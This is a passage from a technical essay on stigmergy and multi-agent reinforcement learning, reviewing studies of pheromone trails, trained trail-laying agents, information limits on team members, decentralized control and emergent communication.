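Both paths start with 100 units. The table gives the average outcome, rounded to whole numbers.

| Round | Ants on short path | Ants on long path | Pheromone on short path afterwards | Pheromone on long path afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 195 | 90 |
| 3 | 68 | 32 | 234 | 77 |
| 4 | 75 | 25 | 268 | 63 |
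| 5 | 81 | 19 | 296 | 50 |
| 6 | 85 | 15 | 319 | 40 |
| 10 | 95 | 5 | 372 | 14 |

At the fork, an ant responds to the strength of two smells without measuring or comparing the lengths of the paths. The short path attracts more ants because ants finish it sooner and so mark it more often. Evaporation helps by removing the smell left in earlier rounds, when the ants were more evenly divided. Without it, only 76 ants would be on the short path in round 10.

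The same mechanism makes the colony slow to change. Suppose a tunnel cuts the long path to 5 metres after round 10, so an ant there can make four round trips per round. About four ants take this path in round 11, and most of the colony doesn't use it until round 20. With real ants the outcome could be worse, because the trail would fade further in any round when no ant took it.

Vellinger, Antonic and Tuci (2025), in *From Pheromones to Policies*, show that a trail like this carries out a learning rule. Their members are hand-designed, simulated worms that choose among patches of food. If $\tau_i$ is the pheromone at patch $i$ and $A_i$ is the attraction of its food, a worm picks the patch with probability

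$$P_i=\frac{\tau_iA_i}{\sum_k\tau_kA_k}$$

A worm that picks patch $i$ leaves an amount $Q$ there, and a fraction $\rho$ of all older pheromone remains. Working through the algebra, the probabilities for the next worm become

$$P_i+r\,(1-P_i)\ \text{ for patch } i,\qquad P_j-r\,P_j\ \text{ for every other patch } j,$$

$$\text{with}\quad r=\frac{QA_i}{\rho\sum_k\tau_kA_k+QA_i}$$

This has the form of cross-learning, a simple reinforcement learning rule that makes a chosen action more likely in proportion to its reward. The worms' own rule stays fixed while the pheromone changes, and the pheromone and food together determine how the next worm will choose. A population with fixed policies can therefore improve with experience without training.

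Vellinger and colleagues fitted the model to recordings of 299 real worms choosing among four patches. The close fit is weak evidence for the pheromone part of the model, because they adjusted the pheromone deposit to match the data, and an earlier formula based on food alone already described such choices well.

Their simulations of a changing environment are more informative. After 100 rounds, the food at one patch lost its value and another patch became attractive. The swarm moved to the new patch in only 13 of 100 runs. When 10% of the worms ignored pheromone and followed only the food, while still leaving pheromone themselves, the swarm moved in every run. When the pheromone lasted only briefly, the swarm moved easily even with very few such explorers. A long-lasting trace helps a swarm stay with its choice of patch, even after the food there has lost its value.

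### Agents trained to lay trails

Ants and worms with hand-written rules show what stigmergy can do, but studying what training produces requires trained members. In *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Pitteri, Guizzo and colleagues (2026) trained 30 agents to organise 300 simulated ants on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. The ants are hand-designed and drawn to pheromone. At each step, every ant leaves 0.01 units of pheromone, and 1.5% of all pheromone evaporates. If the ants sense pheromone too weakly or move too randomly, they wander and no trail forms.

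The trained agents share one policy, and each leaves 1 unit of pheromone per step, a hundred times as much as an ant. Each agent observes the pheromone, the ants and the other trained agents within a 9-by-9 square around it. An agent's reward is higher when the strong pheromone in its square forms a thin, unbranched line with ants on it.

Pitteri and colleagues repeated the training ten times and tested each policy on 42 combinations of sensitivity and randomness in the ants. Trail scores closer to zero are better, and trails are visible when the score is above about −1.6.

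| Who is on the grid | Average trail score |
|---|---|
| 300 ants | −5.99 |
| 300 ants and 30 more that leave 1 unit per step but move like ants | −3.63 |
| 300 ants and 30 trained agents | −1.43 |

The middle row is a good control, and it shows that extra pheromone accounts for about half of the improvement. The average reached the level of visible trails only when the agents had learned where to walk. Results varied between training runs. Seven of the ten policies did about equally well, two failed occasionally and one produced no trails.

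The ants have no nest or food to walk between, so their trails lead nowhere and can't be compared by where they end. The swarm's apparent purpose, a long thin trail, is written into the reward, which is a local version of the score that Pitteri and colleagues used to judge the result. A policy trained with only one type of ant did about as well across all 42 combinations (−1.44), and its trails had much the same shape everywhere. This suggests that the agents walk in a fixed way in every episode and don't adapt their trail to the ants they find.

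It is also uncertain how far the trained agents rely on pheromone as memory, because they can see one another and could stay in line by sight. Hiding the pheromone from them but not from the ants would help to settle this. If the trails then broke up, the agents must have been using the pheromone they had laid.

### Whether traces can replace internal memory

The chalk-marking robot needs no internal memory because its policy responds directly to the mark. Traces are less useful when agents are not designed to respond to them directly. *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Khushiyant, 2025) compares memory and traces in hand-designed agents that can remember where they found food or danger and leave traces there for others. In the main test, seven agents foraged on a 15-by-15 grid, with 50 runs for each design.

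| Design | Food per agent | Grid explored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and traces | 110.2 | 79.5 |
| Memory only | 104.2 | 78.2 |
| Random movement | 74.4 | 84.8 |
| Neither memory nor traces | 61.7 | 85.4 |
| Traces only | 60.6 | 90.1 |

Khushiyant concludes that agents need memory to interpret traces. That is true of these agents, but it may be a result of their design. In the published rules, a trace acts by strengthening an agent's own memories, which carry the largest weight in deciding where the agent goes next. Removing the memory may therefore have removed most of the ways a trace could affect an agent. The ants on the two paths follow their trail without such memory.

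Khushiyant also claims that traces outperform memory when agents are crowded. His theory predicts that the change happens at 0.230 agents per cell, and he reports observing it at about 0.20, an error of 13%. But on the two larger grids, 0.20 is the lowest density with an overall score for both designs, and traces were already ahead there, so the crossover could be at any lower density. The overall score is also hard to interpret because it doesn't match the formula given for it, which multiplies food by 15. Agents with memory still collected more food in every comparison. With 500 agents on the largest grid, they collected 28.7 units each, while agents with only traces collected 24.8.

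### Purposeful swarms without lookahead

A swarm of simple members can appear to pursue a goal even when no member seems able to plan alone. Feedback from the environment may be enough to produce this behavior, or the designer may have put the goal into the reward or the sensors, so the behavior alone is not enough to conclude that the members plan together.

In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated prey that lose a point when a predator touches them and receive a small penalty for moving. The reward includes nothing for staying together, yet the prey form herds. Their networks have no memory, and the prey leave no traces. To see what the prey respond to, Mi and colleagues placed a virtual prey, invisible to the others, at every point of the space and recorded how the network would make it turn.

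The turning direction flips along the lines where the nearest predator changes. The prey collect along these lines, at an average distance of about 0.05, compared with about 0.10 for three hand-written flocking models. When the predators move, the prey return to the lines. Mi and colleagues describe the lines as the prey's desired target.

Fleeing from the nearest predator would have much the same effect. Suppose predators stand at 0 and 10 on a line and a prey starts at 3. It runs right until it passes 5, then turns back because the predator at 10 is now nearer. It hovers around 5 without representing a midpoint or looking ahead. In Mi and colleagues' analysis, the position of the nearest predator influenced turning more than any other input, which fits this explanation. Their map of the network's outputs at each point would look similar whether the network represented the boundary or only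 the nearest predator.

In the other task, trained robots spread out to fill a shape such as a star. In the maps, the critic's estimate of future reward peaks first at the empty centre, then near the edge once the centre fills up. Each robot receives the position of a target cell and of nearby unoccupied cells as inputs, and the critic takes no part in choosing the robots' moves, so the shifting peak need not be a moving goal that the robots formed themselves.

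In *Micro-Swarm Locomotion Optimization in Dynamic Flow using Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Berman and Gal (2026) trained 16 simulated micro-robots to move upstream in a pulsing flow like that in an artery. The flow reverses briefly once a second, and the swarm learned to use the reversals as a ratchet. The reward was for upstream progress and didn't specify this method. The robots affect one another through the fluid, but they leave no lasting marks in it, so this isn't stigmergy. Their networks have no memory either. Each robot senses its own position and velocity and the pressure at four points on its surface, which may be enough to detect a reversal as it happens. If so, the robots can time their movements by reacting to the flow, without predicting it.

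### Pushing a box without sensing the others

Box pushing is a harder case, because agents can move a heavy object together even when they cannot detect one another. Ge and Ji (2024), in *Efficient Training in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained such agents to push a box past obstacles to a goal. At each step, an agent chooses one of six places around the box to push. The agent's only information comes from a sensor in the middle of the box, which measures the angle to the goal and detects whether there is an obstacle or wall within 150 pixels in each of eight directions.

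At the start of training, the agents often push from opposite sides and the box hardly moves. Ge and Ji address this with a random number, called the key, that all agents can read during training. Each key gives every agent the same list of probabilities, one for each place to push. The lists favour combinations of pushes that move the box, so the agents explore in a common direction without exchanging messages. Ge and Ji report that this made training faster and reduced the number of steps per episode.

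Much of the agents' coordination happens through the box. Their combined pushes move it, and its new position and angle determine the next sensor reading. Each agent therefore responds to the combined effect of all the earlier pushes, though it has no information that other agents exist. This fits the definition of stigmergy, with the box as both the medium and the trace.

The goal comes from the designer as well. The sensor gives its direction at every step, and part of the reward is given for each reduction in the distance. In open space, a rule such as "push on the side away from the goal" would be enough. If the sensor gave a false angle, a team following this rule would push the box the wrong way together and look just as purposeful.

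The example doesn't rule out the individual account either. Since every agent receives the same reading, each could have its own copy of any plan, as in OpenAI Five.

Obstacles make lookahead more useful. An experimenter could put the box in a U-shaped enclosure with the goal behind the closed end, so that the team has to push the box away from the goal first. The team could still succeed in one such layout through a learned reaction to that pattern of walls. A stricter test would use new layouts in which the sensor gives the same reading at two places but the right push differs. A team that reliably got both pushes right would have to be using memory somewhere, because the current reading doesn't distinguish the two places. The experimenter could then look for a plan in that memory.

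### When a trail counts as search

A defender of the distributed account can reply that the ants on the two paths do more than react. The colony tries both paths, keeps a running score for each in pheromone, and shifts towards the better one, which most people would call a search if a single program did it.

The reply is right that the colony is searching, but it searches by trial and error. It learns how good a path is by sending ants along it, so it can't reject a path beforehand. The five robots found their route before anyone had to walk it, which is why their search counts as planning.

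Kato and Kobayashi (2025), in *Optimality theory of stigmergic collective information processing by chemotactic cells*, describe a kind of stigmergy that comes closer to planning. Their members are cells without memory that look for a target by following chemical signals. The target gives off one signal, and the cells produce and break down another, whose concentration at place $s$ is $Z(s)$. Kato and Kobayashi derived the cells' rules from reinforcement learning theory and did not train any networks. A cell moves to a neighbouring place $s'$ with probability

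$$\pi(s'\mid s)\propto p(s'\mid s)\,Z(s')^{\gamma}$$

and adjusts the concentration where it is towards

$$e^{\beta r(s)}\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s)\,Z(s')^{\gamma}$$

Here $p$ describes how the cell would move without a signal, $r(s)$ is the strength of the target's own signal, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\beta$ is higher when steering is easier. The logarithm of $Z(s)$, divided by $\beta$, estimates the future reward from $s$. Each estimate builds on neighboring estimates, as the five robots' distances did, but the cells store theirs in the environment.

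Suppose places A, B and C lie in a row that leads to the target. A cell at C detects the target's signal and raises the concentration there. Later, another cell at B responds to the higher concentration at C by raising the concentration at B, and a third cell at A responds to B in the same way. A new cell at A can then follow the rising concentration to the target, although no cell has travelled the whole route. A trail on the two paths can't combine partial journeys like this, because an ant marks a path only after finishing a round trip. In Kato and Kobayashi's model, the concentration at a fork can reflect what lies several steps along each branch, which is much closer to comparing courses of action by their consequences. The cells still have to visit each place to update its estimate.

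The equations for large populations have the same structure as the Keller–Segel model, an established description of how cells gather by sensing and changing the chemicals around them. Kato and Kobayashi take this as a sign that real cells may learn collectively in this way. They also compared the population with a single agent that remembers the whole environment, and report that the population was more robust at getting some of its members to the target.

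An experimenter could test whether trained agents learn to write traces of this sort. One group would explore only the first part of a new maze and another only the second part, with a small overlap where each could find the other's traces. The experimenter would then remove both groups and release new agents at the entrance. If the new agents went straight to the goal, but got lost after the experimenter erased the traces, they would have been following a route that existed only in the environment and that no earlier agent had walked from end to end.

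## What each agent can know, and what that rules out

The new agents in the maze would get lost without the traces because they had observed nothing else that showed the way. What any member of a team has observed likewise limits what it can represent, whatever its network looks like. This limit can rule out some explanations of a team's behaviour before anyone trains a probe.

### The limit on a single member

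Call the episode's goal $G$. A member computes its internal state $m_i$ from its local history $h_i$, perhaps with some random noise. If the noise has nothing to do with the goal, then $m_i$ reveals nothing more about the goal to someone who already knows $h_i$. It follows that

$$I(G;m_i)=I(G;h_i)-I(G;h_i\mid m_i)\le I(G;h_i)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The subtracted term is whatever the history reveals about the goal but the internal state has lost. This is the same inequality that holds between a network's activations and its input, with the whole local history as the input.

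This holds only if the history includes the member's own actions and everything that reaches its network, such as messages and any reward it receives as an input. The noise also has to be independent of the goal, which it isn't if the member chooses the goal itself. For example, if a leader picks one of two towers at random, its internal state contains the choice, but its history doesn't until it moves or sends a message. The limit therefore applies to goals that come from outside the member, such as the door where a parcel has to go.

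Mutual information can't measure how well a member encodes a goal that never changes, as in the StarCraft tasks. The mutual information between any member and such a goal is zero, even if the member's weights encode the goal well.

Memory determines how much of the history can still be in the internal state. A recurrent network can see a sign at the entrance and carry its content for the rest of the episode. A network without memory has only its current observation $o_t$, so the limit becomes

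$$I(G;m_t)\le I(G;o_t)$$

Once the sign is out of view, the network loses the sign's information unless something still in view depends on it, such as a chalk mark or the agent's current direction of movement.

### Four exits

A hall has an exit in each corner, and only one of them is open. All four are equally likely, so identifying the open one takes two bits. Agent A sees whether the open exit is on the north or south side, and agent B sees whether it is on the west or east side. With only its own bit, each agent would guess the right exit half the time.

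The agents could also share a mark on the floor that starts at 0 and flips like the turntable. A flips it if the exit is in the south, and B flips it if the exit is in the east. If A saw north and later finds the mark at 1, B must have flipped it, so the open exit is in the north-east.

| What passes between the agents | Most A can know (bits) | Most B can know (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 1 | 1 |
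| A sends B one bit | 1 | 2 |
| Each sends the other one bit | 2 | 2 |
| Both flip the floor mark, but neither reads it | 1 | 1 |
| Both flip the floor mark, then both read it | 2 | 2 |

In every row, the two agents have two bits between them, and the rows differ only in how those bits are divided. The mark works only if the agents remember what they saw, because an agent that had forgotten its own side would learn just one bit from the mark, which diagonal the exit is on.

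A message cannot give its receiver more bits of information than it contains. If the hall had 16 exits in a four-by-four grid, each agent would see two of the four bits it needed, and a one-bit message would leave the receiver with at most three. These are upper limits, and only an experiment can show how much a trained team's messages convey.

Like the turntable pair, A and B can succeed even when neither can know the goal. Suppose they share a trolley, and A's motor moves it north or south while B's moves it west or east. If each agent drives towards the side it sees, the trolley always reaches the open exit. Without messages, neither agent can represent which exit is open, so the individual account is false for this goal, and we can tell this without a probe. The distributed account is also false, because neither agent has responded to the other.

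But if A can feel the trolley moving east, A's history contains the column, just as it would if B had sent a message. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, still count such a team as having no communication because their model treats messages and physical actions separately, though they acknowledge that actions can work as signals.

### Who knows what, and when

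*Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) uses the term "information structure" for the full description of who knows what and when. Each member knows at least its own observations and actions, and at most those of every member. With complete sharing, all members have the same information. With delayed sharing, they receive one another's observations and actions $k$ steps late. With periodic sharing, they pool all their information every $k$ steps. With no sharing, each member has only its own history.

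If A and B share their observations with a delay of three steps, each has one bit for the first three steps and can have two from the fourth. A probe on A's internal state might then improve suddenly at step four. The improvement would show only that B's observation had arrived, though it would look like a plan forming.

How much communication can help depends on what the members observe. Pynadath and Tambe distinguish four kinds of task: those in which every member observes the full state, those in which only the members' combined observations identify it, those in which even the combined observations may not, and those in which nobody observes anything. In the case of the four exits, the combined observations are enough. Communication makes no difference when every member already observes everything or when none of them observes anything.

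Pynadath and Tambe also prove that a team with free messages loses nothing by sharing every observation. If a team does well with selective or coded messages, a team that shares everything could work out what those messages would have been and act the same way. The proof assumes that messages are instant and noiseless, that each can carry a whole observation, and that no agent forgets anything.

### How hard it is to find a joint policy

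Sharing also affects how hard it is to find the best joint policy. The table gives Pynadath and Tambe's results for a fixed number of steps. A computer can solve problems in P in polynomial time. For problems in NP, it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and for problems in NEXP, the check may take exponential time. Problems in PSPACE need only a polynomial amount of memory. Each entry is "complete", meaning it is among the hardest problems in its class.

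| What the members observe | No messages | Messages that may have a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each observes the full state | P | P | P |
| Their combined observations identify the state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Even their combined observations may not identify it | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nobody observes anything | NP | NP | NP |

Switching off every sensor would make the best policy easier to find, but that policy would usually perform worse. Allowing messages that carry a penalty doesn't make the search easier in the worst case, because the penalty may be too high for the agents to use them. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, similarly found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they studied.

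Dividing the same observations among several agents raises the complexity of planning from PSPACE to NEXP. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes this increase to the lack of a common belief. A single agent can summarise its history as probabilities for the possible states and plan from those. Agents with different histories share no such summary, and each must also allow for what the others might have seen.

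The proof by Bernstein and colleagues that the problem is NEXP-complete shows what this means for a running team. Two agents have to tile a huge square grid under rules about which tiles may be next to each other. Each agent learns one random position, bit by bit, and names a tile for it, without learning the other's position. They lose a point if the positions are the same but the tiles differ, if the positions are adjacent and the tiles don't fit, or if the corner has the wrong tile. To be sure of never losing a point, both agents must have the same correct tiling of the entire grid before they start.

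The only hard part is finding that tiling. During the episode, each agent looks up one tile, without planning or interacting. The complexity results therefore concern the work of a designer or a training algorithm, and a team that performs perfectly on a very hard problem may be looking up its actions in a table.

### A team plan that every member can compute

Members usually share some information but not all of it. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) developed a way to plan from the shared part. Suppose both agents with the trolley can also see a light. They should take the trolley to the open exit if the light is green and to the diagonally opposite exit if it is red.

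Each agent needs a rule that gives a direction for every combination of the light and the side it sees. There are 16 such rules for each agent, so a designer who tried every pair of rules would have to test 256. A coordinator who sees only the light could instead tell each agent how to use its private observation, for example "drive to the side you see". For each colour there are 16 pairs of instructions, so the coordinator has only 32 pairs to consider across the two colours. Nayyar and colleagues give the same counts for a problem of this size.

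No one has to play the coordinator. The instructions depend only on what everyone knows, so each member can work out the instructions for the whole team and all of them will get the same answer. In a longer task, the members use their common information $C_t$ to compute the probabilities

$$\Pi_t=P(X_t,\mathbf{Y}_t,\mathbf{M}_t\mid C_t)$$

where $X_t$ is the state of the environment and $\mathbf{Y}_t$ and $\mathbf{M}_t$ are the members' private observations and memories. From $\Pi_t$ they derive an instruction $\gamma_i$ for each member, which then applies it to its own private information:

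$$a_i=\gamma_i(y_i,m_i)$$

In this formula, $m_i$ is only the private part of the member's memory. Nayyar and colleagues prove that a team loses nothing by planning this way, provided the rules for what to share are fixed in advance and the common information is never lost.

A member can therefore have the team's whole plan without knowing where the team will end up. When the light is green, A can work out that both agents will drive to the side they see, but it doesn't know whether B sees west or east. Whether this supports the individual account depends on how one describes the goal, because A can represent it as "the open exit" but not as "the north-east exit". A probe for the destination would miss A's plan, so the experimenter would have to look for the instructions instead.

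If all members know everything, the instructions become ordinary actions, and each member can plan as if it controlled the whole team. If they share nothing during the episode, $\Pi_t$ depends only on the rules they have been following. A designer can then work out every instruction beforehand, and the members follow those instructions as a convention.

The proof shows that an optimal team could work this way, but not that trained teams do. A trained version of A could steer perfectly with the rule "on green, drive to the side I see" and contain nothing about B.

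### Information from before the episode

Training stores information in the weights, and members have this information in common from the first step. Shared weights give each member a copy of its teammates' policy, but not of their observations. If the open exit is drawn afresh for every episode, the weights contain no information about which exit is open. If the north-east exit were open 90% of the time, the weights could encode that, and both agents would start with a good guess.

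Members with different weights can share information too, if they trained together. The tiling agents need the same tiling, and the landmark agents that trained in fixed positions each learned a favourite landmark. Neither group needs messages to coordinate, because its members rely on a fact about their training that they don't have to observe again.

A shared random seed lets members make the same unpredictable choice. Suppose two guards have to meet at one of two doors every night while a thief watches. If they always use the same door, they meet every time, but the thief soon learns which one. If each tosses a coin, they meet only half the time. If both run the same random number generator from the same seed, they always meet and the thief guesses right only half the time.

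An experimenter who recorded the guards' internal states would find the same door represented in both, changing from night to night, and might take this as evidence of communication. To check, the experimenter could give the guards different seeds. Guards that had relied on a shared seed would then agree only half the time, while guards that tell each other where to go should still meet.

A seed by itself contains no information about the open exit, but an agent can use it to decode a message about the exit. If A flips its one-bit message whenever the seed produces a 1, B can use the seed to decode the message and learn the row, while someone without the seed learns nothing from it. The seed then has to count as part of B's history, because otherwise B's internal state would seem to exceed the limit.

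### Having enough information is not enough

The local history sets an upper limit on what a member's state contains. The member's behaviour sets a lower one, because its next action $a_i$ can depend on the goal only through its internal state:

$$I(G;a_i)\le I(G;m_i)\le I(G;h_i)$$

Suppose A and B exchange their bits before they move the trolley. A's history then contains both bits, but its choice between north and south reveals only one. A's internal state must therefore contain at least one bit about the exit and may contain two. Training doesn't reward A for keeping the column, since the column doesn't affect what A should do. If A instead had to walk to the exit by itself and choose the right corner in a single action, its state would need both bits.

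An agent may need very little information to carry out a long wait, even though the wait can look like planning. Mahajan and Mannan describe a device that sends packets over a channel that is sometimes busy. It learns the state of the channel only by transmitting. In one version, the penalty for transmitting is half the reward for a success, the channel stays in the same state from one step to the next with probability 0.75, and new packets are rare. If the device finds the channel idle, its best policy is to transmit again on the next step if it has a packet, but if it finds the channel busy, it should wait until the seventh step after that. To follow this policy, the device needs to know only whether it has a packet, what state it last found the channel in, and how long ago that was.

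Even if a probe found both bits in A's state, they would satisfy only the information condition for a goal representation, because A does not need the column in the trolley task.

### Does a capable member have to contain a world model?

One result appears to show that an agent must contain more than its task obviously needs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, meaning an approximation of its environment's transition probabilities. These probabilities are the same in every episode, so an agent can learn them in training, and the limit set by its local history doesn't apply to them. For example, an agent may know exactly how the doors work without knowing which exit is open.

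The proof extracts the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time, and a robot starts by raising one arm. If it raises its left arm, it succeeds if at most $r$ of its next ten pulls work. If it raises its right arm, it succeeds if more than $r$ work. A good robot raises its right arm when $r$ is 0, 1 or 2 and its left arm when $r$ is 3 or more. Someone who watched only these first moves could conclude that the lever works about 30% of the time.

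For an agent that is less than perfect, the error in the estimate $\hat P$ of a true probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $n$ is the greatest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle, meaning that its chance of success on every goal up to that length is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If $n$ is 101 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate for the lever is within 0.07 of the truth. Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

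The theorem is about a single agent. Its premises fit a team in some respects, but a member of a team may not meet them.

| Premise | For one member | For the team treated as one agent |
|---|---|---|
| The environment is finite, its rules don't change, and every state can be reached from every other | Teammates belong to the environment, so their policies must be fixed and their memories count as part of the state | Depends on the task; Sokoban fails because a box can't leave a corner |
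| The agent observes the full state | Usually false, though close to true in OpenAI Five | True if the combined observations identify the state |
| The policy is deterministic | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |
| The agent accepts many different goals | True only if the member receives them | True if the team receives them |
| Its success rate on these goals is close to the best possible | Depends on what its teammates do | Hard to achieve with private views, because the comparison is with an agent that sees everything |

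*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of these premises. The result still holds for an agent whose policy is partly random, if $\delta$ is below one half, and for an agent that sees only part of the state. However, the goals still refer to the true state. After its first move, an agent can meet the goals in the proof by acting at random, so it may succeed without knowing where it is. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it might not need a model at all. For example, if every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

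If a team as a whole meets the premises, its joint policy contains the world model, but no single member's policy need contain it. The proof can be extended to single members, although neither paper does this. Suppose the two opening moves in the lever bet differ only in what A does. A then places the bet alone, so A's choices reveal the probability. If the team is good at such bets whichever member places them, each member's policy must contain the model.

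This requires every member to receive the goal and the team to be good at some very odd tasks. Winning at Dota 2, however often, doesn't show that a team can do those tasks. If only a leader has to choose between courses of action, only the leader needs the model. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no model if it only has to reach its goal in the next step. This applies to some followers because they receive a new instruction at every step.

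Where the theorem applies, it shows that the policy contains information that planning could use, but it doesn't locate a plan. The agent receives its goals as inputs, and Richens and colleagues state that the proof doesn't show what the agent uses its model for. Finding out whether a member uses that information to compare possible futures still requires interventions.

### What each condition rules out

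The table concerns goals that come from outside the team and change between episodes.

| Condition | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The members' combined histories contain no information about the goal | Knowledge of the goal in any member or in the joint state | Success by trial and error, or with a policy that suits every goal |
| Each member sees part of the goal, and nothing passes between them | A member that knows the whole goal; a plan formed by interaction | A convention; a conditional team plan in every member |
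| One member can send another a short message | The sender learning from the exchange; the receiver gaining more bits than the message has | The receiver as the only member that knows the goal |
| Members share their observations after a delay | Knowledge of what only a teammate has seen until it arrives | Either account once it has arrived |
| Members can read marks left in the environment | Knowledge of what is only in a mark before reading it | A plan in the marks, in the members that read them, or in both |
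| Members have no internal memory | An internal state with information that is missing from the current observation | Working out the goal again at every step; using the environment as memory |
| Every member receives all the observations | Missing information as the reason why a member doesn't represent the goal | A plan in every member, in one, in their interaction, or nowhere |
| Members share only weights, a convention or a random seed | Knowledge of a goal drawn afresh for each episode | Coordination without messages; internal states that match |
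| The team as a whole meets the premises of the world-model theorem | A joint policy that contains no model of the environment | Which members' policies contain it, and whether any member plans with it |

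## Experiments that change what agents share

A member's local history limits what it can represent, but we can't tell from that limit what a team learns to do with the information its members receive. To find out, experimenters can change what agents observe or how much they can send, and see how the team changes. We can't tell where a plan is from performance alone, so it matters whether an experiment also examined the agents' internal states or messages.

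### One agent that knows the goal

Karnowski and Hutchins (2013), in *Learning complementary action with differences in goal knowledge*, compared several ways for an agent to help move an object towards a goal that only its partner knows. Two simulated agents must push a block from the bottom of a 20-by-20 grid towards a goal at the top, keeping it close to a fixed path. The goal is on the left in some trials and on the right in others. Both agents observe the block's horizontal position, and agent 1 always knows the goal. The conditions differ in what agent 2 has.

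| Condition | What agent 2 has besides the block's position | What agent 2's feedback depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Independent knowledge of the goal | The goal | Distance from the correct path |
| Purely physical coordination | Nothing | Distance from the nearer path |
| External signal | A 0 or 1 that agent 1 produced one step earlier | Distance from the nearer path |
| Internal representation | A running probability for each goal | Distance from both paths, weighted by these probabilities |
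| Signal and representation | Both | Distance from both paths, weighted by these probabilities |

The agents used Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Over 5,000 trials, teams with a signal learned to stay closer to the correct path than teams in which both agents knew the goal. Teams whose second agent tracked probabilities did even better. Both kinds of team also outperformed teams that coordinated only through the block.

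Knowing the goal was worse than receiving a signal about it, which is odd. There are only two goals, so a one-bit signal can add little for an agent that already knows which one is correct. The difference probably comes from how the agents learned. Agent 2's feedback also differed between conditions, so the study can't separate the effects of information and feedback.

Karnowski and Hutchins built the internal representation into agent 2, which updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule using a bell curve around each goal. When the block is one square left of centre, a single observation raises the probability of the left goal from 50% to 90%, even if the block is there only because agent 2 happened to push it that way. They measured performance and one behavioural statistic, the mutual information between the block's position and the angle of agent 2's pushes. They did not test what either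 agent had learned to represent.

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, varied how much an agent's movements reveal. An agent called Alice knows which of the two top corners of a 5-by-5 grid holds a reward. During training, she receives a bonus of $\beta$ times the information that her actions give about the goal:

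$$I(A;G\mid S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_g(a\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(a\mid s)\big)\big]$$

Here $\pi_g$ is her policy for goal $g$, $\pi_0$ is the average of her policies for both goals, and KL measures how much the two differ. On a given square, Alice's move reveals one bit about the goal if she always goes left for one goal and right for the other, and nothing if she goes up for both. With a positive $\beta$, she revealed the goal with her first move, while with a negative $\beta$ she went straight up for as long as possible before turning, which took her no longer.

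Strouse and colleagues then fixed Alice's policy and trained a second agent, Bob, who could watch her but didn't know the goal. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the reward when Alice had learned to hide the goal. In another game, Alice took a longer route in about half of the training runs with a negative $\beta$ to fetch a master key that fits both doors, so that her choice of key wouldn't give away the door.

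Besides measuring performance, the study describes Bob's internal state. His memory of Alice's moves is a single number, and its sign came to represent the goal. An experimenter could test whether Bob uses the sign by flipping it during an episode and seeing whether he heads for the other corner.

### Agents that settle on a goal together

In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2023), two agents choose their own goals in a room with six landmarks. The 21 possible goals are the six single landmarks and the 15 pairs, which the agents have to cover together. If both agents choose at random, they pick the same goal in one of 21 episodes on average, and many other combinations are impossible to satisfy.

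The researchers' solution, the goal-coordination game, takes place before each episode. Each agent has a table $C$ with a row for every goal and a column for each of 30 messages. One agent, picked at random as the leader, chooses a goal and sends a message that its table favours for that goal. The follower then chooses a goal that its own table favours for that message. Afterwards, each agent updates the entry it used towards the average reward $\bar r$ that it received with that combination:

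$$C(g,m)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,C(g,m)+\alpha\,\bar r(g,m)$$

The agents never see each other's tables, goals or rewards, yet their tables came to agree on most goals without a central controller. Some disagreements arose because they earned more reward. In a version with larger rewards for pairs, for example, some followers responded to a message about a single landmark by choosing a pair that included it, since the leader would cover that landmark anyway.

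In the final tests, the researchers assigned both agents the same goal, so the agents needed no messages.

| How the agents got their goals in training | Average test reward | How often an agent went to its preferred landmark of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each chose independently | 0.828 | 72% |
| Designers gave both the same goal in half of the episodes | 0.913 | 81% |
| Designers gave both the same goal in every episode | 0.917 | 92% |
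| Goal-coordination game | 0.914 | Not given |

Telling each agent both goals did not help much when the agents still chose their goals independently. They lacked practice with goals they could achieve together. Messages therefore improved the team by changing what it experienced in training. The last column suggests that aligned goals also encouraged a convention about who goes where, much as fixed positions did in the landmark task of Matiisen and colleagues. Nisioti and colleagues measured performance and inspected the tables, but the policies receive their goals as inputs, so the study provides little evidence about whether the agents' networks form a plan.

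### Sending information and using it

A robot may announce the correct exit in every episode while its partner ignores the announcement. Another robot may beep at random and make its partner stop each time. Lowe and colleagues call the first case positive signalling and the second positive listening in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019). There is signalling if a message depends on what the sender observes or does. There is listening if the receiver's policy $\pi$ responds differently to some message $m$ than to a blank one:

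$$\pi(o,m)\neq\pi(o,\mathbf 0)$$

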